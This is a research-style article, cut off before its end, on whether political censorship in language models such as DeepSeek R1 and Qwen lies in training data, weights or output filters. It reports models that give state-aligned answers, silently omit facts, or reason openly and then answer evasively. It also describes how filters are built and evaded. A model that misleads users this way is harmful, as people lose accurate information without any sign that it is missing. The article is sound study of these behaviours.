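# Can political censorship in a language model be confined to specific data, weights or outputs?

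## What is political censorship in a language model, and what would it mean to confine it?

Political censorship in a language model is the withholding or altering of politically sensitive information to suit a state or another authority. A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers have studied such censorship mostly in models from China, where regulations require companies to keep certain content out of their services, but any government or company that helps make a model could do the same. It is still unclear whether the censorship sits in a part that an engineer could remove without changing the rest, such as a blocklist or a small set of the model's internal numbers, or runs through the whole system.

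Suppose a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. A factual answer would state that students and other protesters occupied the square for weeks to demand political reform, that the army opened fire on civilians in Beijing from the night of 3 June into the next day, and that estimates of the dead range from hundreds to thousands. In a *refusal*, the model declines to answer. When Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked DeepSeek's R1 model about the square's historical significance, it replied "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." In a *deflection*, the model changes the subject, often with a stock sentence and without saying that it has declined. It might propose another topic or describe the square's size and monuments. In a *state-aligned answer*, the model presents the official account as fact, for instance that the government put down a political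 disturbance and so preserved the stability on which later prosperity rested.

A fluent official account is harder to recognize as censorship than a refusal, because it gives the user no sign that anything is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that refusals fell and state-aligned answers rose across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image-reading models. A researcher who counted only refusals would have recorded that as progress, and would also have missed deflection. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a substantial share of political answers in Chinese redirect the user to official channels or offer heavily qualified help.

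Some cases don't fit this scheme well. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) quote a Chinese model that identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons, a claim that no official account makes. Pan and Xu treat a completely wrong answer as a sign of censorship because it withholds the right one, but they acknowledge that a model may also give a wrong answer because it has little information about the subject.

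Ordinary safety refusals can also be mistaken for political censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that an OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, censored about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, because many asked for something harmful regardless of the politics. They built their own set by dropping every prompt that any of three comparison models flagged as unsafe and keeping those that R1 still censored. A score can also mix disagreement with a position and the withholding of information, as it does in Ko's *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scores answers about Taiwan's sovereignty and automatically fails any that contain the phrase "One China principle". On the written criteria, even an answer that only attributed the phrase to Beijing would fail.

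### How developers make and serve a model

Developers build a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict the next *token* (roughly a word or part of one) in a very large corpus of web pages, books and code. Each prediction error slightly changes the network's *weights*, billions of numbers that start out random. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on example questions with good answers, then has it produce its own answers, scores them with a reward signal (from human raters, another model or fixed rules), and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both stages normally change the same weights, so post-training does not add a separate part that could be removed later, which explains much of the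 difficulty of confining censorship.

A company then serves the model from its own machines. Its software may add hidden instructions before each question, screen the question or the answer, or delete text that has already appeared. An *output filter* is a separate program that blocks or deletes text before or after the model produces it, and it is not part of the weights. People who download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computers don't use any of the company's software.

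Censorship can enter at any of these points. A state that deletes posts and closes sites reduces the text available in its language before a developer collects any of it, and official positions fill part of the gap. Pan and Xu discuss both effects as partial explanations of their results. The developer may then filter the corpus further. In post-training, example answers can demonstrate a refusal or the official wording, and raters can reward either. Finally, a filter outside the model can censor a conversation. Pan and Xu describe how certain prompts made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic, after which the earlier conversation vanished from the chat history. A language model only outputs text, so another program must have deleted the conversation. A refusal alone doesn't show where it came from, because the same sentence could come from a filter, from post-training, or conceivably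 from refusals in the pretraining corpus.

### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of *layers*, usually a few dozen. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and carries that vector up through the stack. This running vector is the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *Attention heads* move information from one token position to another, so that at the word "Square" the vector can take up the fact that "Tiananmen" came just before. An *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own, and many researchers associate these blocks with the recall of facts. Writing h for the vector at one position, and leaving out some rescaling, a typical layer performs two additions:

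h ← h + Attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

After the last layer, the network converts h at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can also add to the stream or subtract from it. A *direction* is a vector whose strength in the residual stream tracks a concept or a behaviour. *Ablation* is removing a direction or a component to see what changes, and *activation steering* is adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs. Dozens of heads and MLP blocks can each contribute a little to the same direction, so censorship that appears as a single direction might still come from many components. A censored answer presumably also takes several steps. Some components must detect that the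 prompt concerns June 1989, others must connect that subject with a refusal or an official wording, and later ones must produce the words.

### Cause, mechanism and effects

Asking where censorship is in a language model can mean asking about its *cause*, its *mechanism* or its *effects*. The cause is the documents, examples or rewards, at some stage of training, that made the model behave this way. Researchers look for it by training models with and without the suspected data and comparing them. The mechanism is the set of components that produce the behaviour in the finished model, and researchers look for it by ablating parts of that model. The effects are the range of prompts and tasks on which the behaviour shows, which researchers can test without access to the weights.

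Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. If a base model answers freely and its post-trained version refuses, post-training caused the refusal, but the change may be in one layer or in all of them. If subtracting a direction ends the refusals, that direction is part of the mechanism, but the result doesn't show which data produced it.

A local cause can also have widespread effects. A few thousand post-training examples on a dozen subjects change weights that the model uses for everything else, and the learned caution may spread to related subjects. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice on the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest this may be because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Conversely, a widespread cause could have a local effect. Decades of deletions across millions of web pages might only leave a model ignorant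 of one name.

### Four tests of confinement

Censorship is *confined*, in the strict sense, if one part of the system produces it and removing that part ends the censorship without changing anything else. It is *distributed* if many parts produce it at once, so that removing any one of them leaves the behaviour largely in place. The part can be a filter, a component of the network or a set of training data. A claim that censorship is confined to a part must pass four tests.

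A part of the system is *necessary* if removing it ends the censorship, including deflections and state-aligned answers as well as refusals. This test can miss parts that back each other up. If a filter and a trained refusal both cover the same subject, removing only one changes nothing the user sees, so each fails the test even though each is censoring. A part is *sufficient* if adding it to an uncensored model produces censorship.

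*Selectivity* means that removing the censorship changes nothing else. This rules out passing the necessity test by ablating the components that recognise the subject, which would stop the model refusing questions about 1989 only because it could no longer recognise what they are about. It also rules out a removal that ends refusals to help build a bomb as well as political refusals. *Durability* means that the censorship does not return after further training or when someone asks the question in another language.

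A keyword blocker is a program that replaces any answer containing a listed phrase with an apology. Attached to an honest model, it passes all four tests. Switching it off restores the blocked answers, and attaching it to a different honest model censors the same phrases there. Removing it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and further training can't bring it back, although the company can reinstall it in a minute. The blocker may be crude and suppress an occasional recipe that contains a listed word, but it still passes the selectivity test, which concerns what its removal disturbs.

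At the other extreme would be a model pretrained only on a corpus in which someone had deleted or rewritten every reference to the 1989 protests. No component of this model would be withholding the facts, because the model never learned them. A researcher could ablate one direction after another and damage the model without recovering them. Fine-tuning would add the true account alongside biographies, dates and later policies that still presuppose the false one, so the correction might fail when a question raised the subject in an unexpected way. Training on the original corpus would have prevented the censorship, and training another network on the altered corpus would reproduce it. The cause is therefore confined to an identifiable set of documents, but the mechanism is not confined to any component of the model, and the only clean way to remove the censorship is to train the model again.

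R1 matches neither extreme. Naseh and colleagues found that it censors even when run on a private machine without a company filter, which a keyword blocker could not explain. It also doesn't seem to be a model with an altered history throughout. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1's written reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than its final answers on nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics. This evidence is only suggestive, because reasoning that merely repeats the question would also raise the count.

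### What the Chinese rules require

Chinese regulation acts on data, weights and filters at once. Since 15 August 2023, the central government has enforced its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires public services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 7, training data must come from lawful sources. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services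 and 306 apps had completed registration by November 2025.

Technical documents turn these articles into numerical requirements. The first was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published it in February of that year. The document lists 31 risks and sets the following thresholds.

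| Object of the check | Threshold in TC260-003 |
| --- | --- |
| A single source of training data | Unusable if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information |
| The whole training corpus | At least 96% acceptable in a manual sample of 4,000 items or more; at least 98% in an automated sample of 10% or more |
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries or more, with weekly updates (recommended) |
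| The model's answers | At least 90% acceptable on 1,000 or more test questions |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused, from a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At most 5% refused, from a sample of 300 or more |

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) replaced it on 1 November 2025. The new standard keeps the figures but moves most of them to an appendix labelled "for reference". The 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent minimum for answers remain in the main text. The chapter on training data no longer includes the flat ban on using information that China's cybersecurity rules block.

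The 90 percent minimum matters most for confinement. Both documents apply it to the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot meet it with an output filter. The weights have to produce acceptable answers, and the 2025 standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples to achieve this. Providers must also use keywords and classifiers to screen what users type, and suspend users who persist.

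The cap on refusals also encourages state-aligned answers. The questions that a model should answer cover China's system, history, image and heroic martyrs, so a model that refuses everything political fails. It has to give answers that contain none of the listed risks, and state-aligned answers meet that requirement. The 2024 document also requires providers to guide the model towards "positive" content. The list of risks puts subversion and separatism beside terrorism and obscenity. A developer who builds one fine-tuning set from it trains political and ordinary safety refusals together, which could make them hard to separate later.

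Enforcement affects companies' data and filters as well as their paperwork. Pan and Xu cite the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign during which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved the classifiers that block politically sensitive text. They caution that their comparison of models is observational and cannot show that the rules caused the censorship they measured.

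### Why most of the evidence comes from Chinese open-weight models

Ablation and further training both require access to a model's weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights for models that censor, whereas researchers can do little with a closed model beyond prompting it. The sensitive subjects are also unusually well documented. Naseh and colleagues derived 96 categories of them with the help of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but survived in the archive of China Digital Times, an independent media organisation. Pan and Xu drew on social media posts that censors had removed, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Without these records, researchers would struggle to tell what an evasive answer had left out.

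The downloadable weights censor even though the Interim Measures exempt developers who offer no service to the mainland public. A plausible reason is that TC260's 2024 document required any company building a service on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator, so developers who want domestic customers have an incentive to build compliance into the weights. Results from Qwen and DeepSeek may therefore not generalize to models built under other rules. If a government regulated only what users see, developers could leave censorship entirely to filters, and it would be far easier to remove from their models.

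## What do the outputs show, and can a filter on outputs do the censoring?

Most of the evidence on political censorship in language models consists of chatbots' answers, because anyone can collect them without access to the weights. Answers show which subjects are censored, in which languages and in what form, much better than they show how the censorship works. Filters are a partial exception, because a program that blocks text outside the model sometimes leaves traces that a trained refusal does not, and because researchers can compare a company's service with the same weights running elsewhere.

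### How much more do Chinese models withhold?

Pan and Xu asked each of nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a stock phrase that human readers had identified beforehand. They also recorded the length of each answer and whether it was "completely inaccurate", meaning it missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

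When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even excluding refusals. The two groups differed less consistently in accuracy. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models, but Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within the American range. Baichuan may have scored well partly because a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to get them wrong.

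Some of the inaccurate answers were state-aligned. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Another described how the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. The accuracy measure therefore catches some censorship that a count of refusals would miss, but only when the key facts are missing, so an answer that gives the facts and then explains them away would count as accurate.

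The gap in refusals could have causes other than deliberate restriction. Chinese training text might lack the facts, Chinese customers might want different things, or the Chinese models might simply be weaker. Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations by asking the same questions in English. Every model refused more in Chinese, but the language made much less difference than the model's country of origin. If facts missing from Chinese text were the main cause, switching to English should have reduced refusals more. The gap between the two groups of models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. That counts against general weakness, but it is a poor test of the missing-text explanation. Pan and Xu chose these questions partly by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on their subjects, so a model trained on censored text would do better on them too.

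ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, and the version tested was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This fits the idea that regulation raised refusals, but it is only one model, and the study is observational.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to "tell me about" 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and military figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3 percent of the 156,486 answers were refusals. To find omissions, the researchers had another model check whether each description credited or blamed the person under the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of international crimes. Leaving out a detail counted as soft censorship only if enough of the models mentioned it,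 so the method misses omissions that most models share.

All parts of the panel showed some censorship, mainly on matters close to the provider's home audience, and some providers had much higher rates for figures from their own country. Models typically either refused to answer or omitted information, rarely both, so a count of refusals would miss nearly all the censorship by a provider that relies on omission. Noels and colleagues also discarded the 8.8 percent of answers that were hallucinations, because they thought a provider was unlikely to make its model invent things. They would therefore exclude the answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, which Pan and Xu count as censorship.

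American models are also an imperfect baseline. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta more than twice as likely to refuse to criticize governments in countries that restrict political speech. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested ten models and found that the average gap between Chinese and American developers depended on which models were included. To avoid needing a neutral baseline, the researchers compared each model with itself, changing one detail of a request and keeping the rest the same. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also refused more when the request would help people organize, even peacefully and in support of the government, and general caution would not produce these differences.

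Findings differ on how much the user's language matters. CEIAS asked models about politics in other countries and found that, on the most affected topics, 24 percent of answers in English and 59 percent in Mandarin contained significant insertions of official Chinese framing. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which put over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, found almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The two studies used different models and prompts, and a chatbot that already gives the official account in English can't move much closer to it in another language.

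In September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to between 17 and 41 percent of them, compared with 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small. Even Claude did not give balanced answers to 30 percent of the questions, so an unbalanced answer is not always a censored one. Jarvis AI points out that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and has a commercial interest in the comparison, although it published its method and sample answers.

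In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) found that some Chinese models criticize the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Ozerov measures "pro-China lean", which is broader than censorship because it includes any agreement with an official position, even when that position is accurate.

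### Why a falling refusal rate can mislead

Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7 percent of them and answered the other 97.3 percent with template-like statements favourable to China. When asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 wrote a paragraph calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China's territory, with almost nothing about the movement.

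The balance can also change from one version of a model to the next. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked models from three generations of Alibaba's Qwen 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored every answer that wasn't a refusal on a scale from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts).

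| Model | Release | Refusals | Average state-aligned score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Qwen3.5 refused least often of the three generations, but its answers had the highest possible score for state alignment. The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, so they could write a neutral account of a government killing protesters.

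These rates are based on only 16 questions, so one refusal is 6.2 percent and four are 25 percent. A model that refused none could still have a true refusal rate of around 20 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. The judge also tagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short stock statements, as resembling refusals.

Gemini's reliability as a judge is also in doubt. In a related experiment, Frank compared its labels with a human reader's on 96 answers. Gemini labelled 43 of them evasive, and the human agreed about only 14. The human considered most of the other 29 partly factual, generic or accurate. Scoring answers out of 5 is a different task, but a judge that mistakes incomplete answers for political ones would probably inflate those scores too. Human readers did support part of the result, finding official framing in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers. Frank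 acknowledges that human readers did not check Qwen3.5's perfect score. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Qwen answers these questions in official terms, but much less safe to conclude that it does so more than it did in 2024.

Two other sources suggest the same shift. As the previous section described, Yang and colleagues saw refusals give way to state-aligned answers in Qwen's image-reading models. LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* places the recent Qwen 3.7 Max further towards the Chinese end of its scale than the older and smaller Qwen3 32B in all six categories of Chinese politics. However, LatticeFlow AI sells risk-control tools, and the difference in model size may also have affected the result. Not every developer has made this shift. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions in Aleph Alpha's benchmark.

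Frank also warns about short tests. A wider screen compared how often 46 models censored questions about China and matching questions about the West. With eight prompts of each kind, Moonshot's Kimi K2 showed a gap of 88 percentage points and one version of DeepSeek V3 a gap of 75. With 32 prompts, the gaps were 9 and minus 3. The gap for Baidu's Ernie rose from minus 50 to plus 74. One changed answer out of eight moves a rate by only 12.5 points, so the first prompts were probably unrepresentative or the models answered inconsistently. Of the 38 models that returned usable data, 29 ended up with a gap of 10 points or less. Four had a gap above 20 points, including one American model, Amazon's Nova, at 38.

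### How an output filter works

A keyword filter first normalizes the text by converting traditional Chinese characters to simplified ones and removing spaces or punctuation that might break up a word. It then compares the result with a list of keywords. Searching for thousands of entries one at a time would be slow, so the program can compile the list into a branching table and read the text once, keeping track of every entry that could still match. When an entry matches in full, the program returns an error, substitutes a stock sentence or ends the conversation.

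Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks for a list of phrases can't match one until its last character arrives, and by then the user may have read the sentences leading up to it. The company can delete what is already on the screen, which would explain answers that vanish halfway through. It can also delay the display. If the longest phrase on the list has L characters, holding back the most recent L − 1 characters keeps all of a listed phrase off the screen, but the user would still see the text before it.

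Keyword filters miss anything that is not on their list. Chinese internet users have long written "May 35th" for 4 June, and a censor who adds that phrase can't block the next one until it appears. Keyword filters also block harmless text, such as a hotel booking for 4 June if the date itself is on the list.

A classifier filter handles paraphrase by scoring the whole passage. It is a second model, usually much smaller than the language model, that developers train on examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It gives each text a score p between 0 and 1, and the service blocks the text if p is above a threshold t. Lowering t blocks more sensitive answers but also more harmless ones.

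Because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, even a fairly accurate classifier makes many mistakes of the second kind. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* introduced a classifier that told sanitized Chinese text from unsanitized text with 91 percent accuracy. Its purpose was to measure bias in language models, but the figure gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose a filter is right 91 percent of the time on both kinds of text, and that 100 of 10,000 answers are sensitive. Then

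sensitive answers blocked = 0.91 × 100 = 91

harmless answers blocked = 0.09 × 9,900 = 891

Nine in every ten blocked answers would be harmless. A company could raise the threshold to block fewer harmless answers, but it would also let through more of the sensitive ones. It can reduce the problem by running the classifier only on conversations flagged by a keyword, but the classifier would then miss sensitive answers in conversations that contain no listed keyword.

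Filters of this kind are easy to turn off when the provider allows it. Noels and colleagues note that developers who use Google's Gemini through its programming interface (API) can switch off all but a core set of safety filters, while people who use the app cannot. Both groups use the same model, and only the program around it differs.

### Can an outsider tell a filter from a trained refusal?

Noels and colleagues treat two kinds of refusal as signs of a filter: an error message in place of an answer, and a canned refusal, which they define as an identical sentence returned for many different questions. They attribute the remaining refusals, which vary in wording, to fine-tuning, because a model picks its words partly at random and seldom repeats itself exactly.

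R1 shows why the second rule is unreliable. Naseh and colleagues recorded it refusing with an apology followed by a sentence about being a helpful and harmless assistant. R1 generates this refusal from its weights, although it looks like a message from a filter. A model that sees the same sentence often enough in training can learn to reproduce it word for word. An error message is better evidence of a filter, because a server error comes from the surrounding software.

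Several Qwen models that Frank reached through an API returned too many errors to score. Frank considers this consistent with extra filtering by the host, but overloaded servers and expired accounts also cause errors. The paper compares these hosted models with Qwen3-8B, which has different weights, so the host isn't the only difference. Its figures for Qwen3-8B are also hard to reconcile, since one experiment found 12.5 percent refusals on English questions and another found 74 percent censorship. The errors may well come from a filter, but they don't show how much of Qwen's censorship is due to it.

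### The same models with and without the company's software

A better test would run identical prompts through a company's service and through the same weights on a private machine. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes an early version of this comparison, in which Alibaba's Qianwen (the Chinese name for Qwen) and Baichuan's model responded differently on Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly published models, than on platforms aimed at users in China. Something outside the published weights probably changed the answers, but it could as easily have been a hidden instruction or a different version of the model as a filter.

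The evidence for DeepSeek comes from separate studies. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025, when any filter the company used there would have been active. The researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times's archive of deleted articles. Four prompts returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing. In another 72 cases, R1's written reasoning mentioned at least one keyword from the prompt, but its final answer mentioned none. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, produced any of these results.

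| Model and access | Prompts | What the researchers counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 through DeepSeek's API | 646 topics, in Chinese | Error or empty reply | 1.9% |
| R1 through DeepSeek's API | The same | Final answer with none of the prompt's keywords | 11.1% |
| R1, whose published weights censor without the API | 2,880 questions, 30 in each of 96 categories | Template answer or refusal | Above 90% in 86 categories |
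| DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's Azure | 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored | Template answer or refusal | 13.4% |

In the first and third rows, R1 seems to censor less on DeepSeek's own service than its weights do elsewhere. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* mistakenly attributes the higher rates to smaller models distilled from R1. Naseh and colleagues measured those rates on the full R1 and found almost no censorship in the distilled versions. Different definitions of censorship explain much more of the gap. A paragraph that repeats the word "Taiwan" and then recites the official position counts as censored in the third row but uncensored in the second. The prompts also differ, since many of the 646 topics are social issues that officials discuss in public.

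How the company serves the model may also matter. In the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues describe, R1 skips its reasoning and goes directly to the template. Through DeepSeek's API, every prompt that got past the block produced some reasoning. The API software may have prompted the model to reason, or questions about social issues in Chinese may not trigger the skipping. In either case, the censorship rate for a hosted model is not simply the rate for its weights plus whatever a filter adds.

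A filter between R1's reasoning and its final answer might explain the gap between them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested for something similar by giving R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt and treating V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers more often lacked words such as "objective", "dimension", "suggestion" and "transparency", which the researchers interpret as suppression of critical and evaluative language. But V3 received the reasoning with no question attached, so it may have responded by reviewing it. We would expect "objective", "dimension" and "suggestion" in feedback on an essay. V3 also censors some of the same subjects, so it is a doubtful standard for an uncensored answer.

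The 72 answers that dropped every keyword are more convincing because that count doesn't depend on V3, but a filter isn't needed to explain them. A single model trained to reason openly and answer cautiously would produce the same result, whereas filtering would take one program to remove the relevant content and another to write a fluent replacement. A filter could, however, easily replace an answer with a stock sentence.

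Microsoft ran V3 on Azure without DeepSeek's own filter, and the model still gave template answers to 1,296 of the prompts and refused 48, most of them about Tiananmen Square. R1's results across languages also suggest that the censoring is not confined to a filter. When Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. (English is 100 percent by construction, since they had kept only the prompts that R1 censored in English.) A keyword list would need Farsi entries to censor the Farsi prompts. A trained model can carry behavior over from one language to another, though the lower rates suggest that it does so incompletely.

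*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* also found extra refusals for requests about China in other developers' models, including open-weight ones. However, its experiments could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the surrounding software.

### What deleting text can and cannot do

A filter can block a known phrase, even within hours of an event that the model has never read about. Retraining takes much longer, so even a company whose model already censors has a reason to keep a filter. A filter that only deletes text can remove an honest answer, but it can't replace it with an official account like R1's paragraph about Taiwan. A filter could paste in a prepared text, but that would fit only the questions someone had anticipated. A program that could write a suitable official answer to any question would itself be a language model, with the censorship in its own weights.

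The same limits apply to anyone who uses a filter against censorship. A company that builds a product on R1 could scan its answers for stock refusals and send those questions to another model. On the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected, the scan would catch the 2.7 percent of answers that were refusals and miss the rest. A classifier trained on official phrasing would catch more of the templated answers. It would have more trouble with the answer in which Qwen 3.6, according to Jarvis AI, described censorship in the United States in fairly balanced terms and then ended by defending China's approach to the internet. Even a perfect detector would only show that something was wrong with an answer, so the company would have to get the missing facts from another source.

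Switching off the visible blocking on DeepSeek's API would have restored at most 12 of the 646 answers in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. The 72 answers without keywords and any that gave the official account in full would probably have stayed the same. The filter is therefore not necessary for most of R1's censorship. Filtering may account for a larger share of the censorship in consumer apps, where companies have more reason to block text, and in the older models that ChinaTalk compared.

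Whatever remains after that is in the weights, but an answer alone often can't show whether the model is withholding a fact or never learned it. Asking in a second language sometimes can. GLM-Z1, another Chinese open-weight model, gave Frank detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. When asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, though it had clearly learned the facts. The model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist might have been withholding the correct answer, or its training data might have contained too little about him for it to learn who he was.

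## Can filtering the training data put censorship in or take it out?

Training data can lead a model to censor in three ways. The data can lack a fact, so the model cannot report it and may invent something instead, as perhaps happened with the answer about Liu Xiaobo. It can contain the fact but have so many more official accounts than independent ones that the official wording becomes the most likely answer to a question. Or it can contain examples of censored answers, such as a stock statement given in reply to questions about Taiwan, which teach the model to respond that way even if it has learned more about the subject.

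Developers filter training data by deleting documents. This can leave gaps in what a model learns, and deleting one side's accounts can skew the model toward the other side. Filtering can also remove examples of censored behaviour, if someone can find them. But it can't restore missing facts, so a developer who starts with text from a censored internet has to add documents from elsewhere.

### How a corpus filter works

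Pretraining corpora contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, so developers filter them with programs that resemble output filters. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several large developers have mentioned filtering out harmful text without explaining precisely what they removed or how. The researchers published their own full pipeline for keeping hazardous biological knowledge out of a model.

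The pipeline first searched the whole corpus for a blocklist of key terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the rest, and the pipeline discarded those above a threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the language model. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and discard every document with two or more blocklist terms.

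Filtering by keyword works fairly well for virology, which has a technical vocabulary, but people write about politics in ordinary words. "Tiananmen" also appears in travel guides and in accounts of the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. A filter that deletes every page containing "4 June 1989" would also delete pages about Poland, which held a landmark election that day. It would miss a former student's memoir that refers only to "that spring". A blocklist in Chinese would miss accounts in English or Farsi, and models carry some of what they learn in one language over to others.

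A filter that caught every direct account of the 1989 killings in Beijing would still leave clues. Articles about the European arms trade mention an embargo on China that dates from that year. Biographies of exiled writers record that they left the country that summer, and reports from Hong Kong describe annual candlelight vigils. A model trained on thousands of such documents could infer that soldiers shot civilians, or something close to it, even if none of them says so. To prevent that, the filter would have to delete these documents too, and the model would lose a good deal of information about trade, literature and Hong Kong.

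### When official accounts outnumber the others

A state can skew a corpus without deleting anything by publishing a lot of free text that other sites copy. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this text ends up in training data. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set made from web pages, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles.

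About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Matches were much more common among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, at 3.3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The true share of state-influenced text is probably higher, because Waight and colleagues could compare the documents with only two of the many kinds of official material.

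Blocking government sites and state newspapers would miss most of this text, because only 12 percent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news domain. The lists needed for such a filter are improving. For example, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduced a dataset of 118 million state media articles labelled by outlet. Comparing the text itself would catch more than filtering by source, but would also remove a critical article that quoted an official speech at length.

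The Chinese rules don't require filtering to remove all unacceptable material from the training data. TC260's 2024 document set a minimum pass rate of 98 percent for an automated sample of the corpus. A corpus the size of the Chinese part of CulturaX could therefore pass with about 3.8 million unacceptable documents, far more than a model needs to learn a great deal about a forbidden subject.

To test how official text affects a model, Waight and colleagues further pretrained copies of Meta's Llama 2 13b, which they chose partly because it had been trained on relatively little Chinese text. They trained one copy on news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted news by topic and date, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese documents from CulturaX. They then gave each copy the same kind of ordinary post-training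 in English. Finally, they asked each copy 144 questions about China and counted how often its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. A rate of 50 percent would mean no difference.

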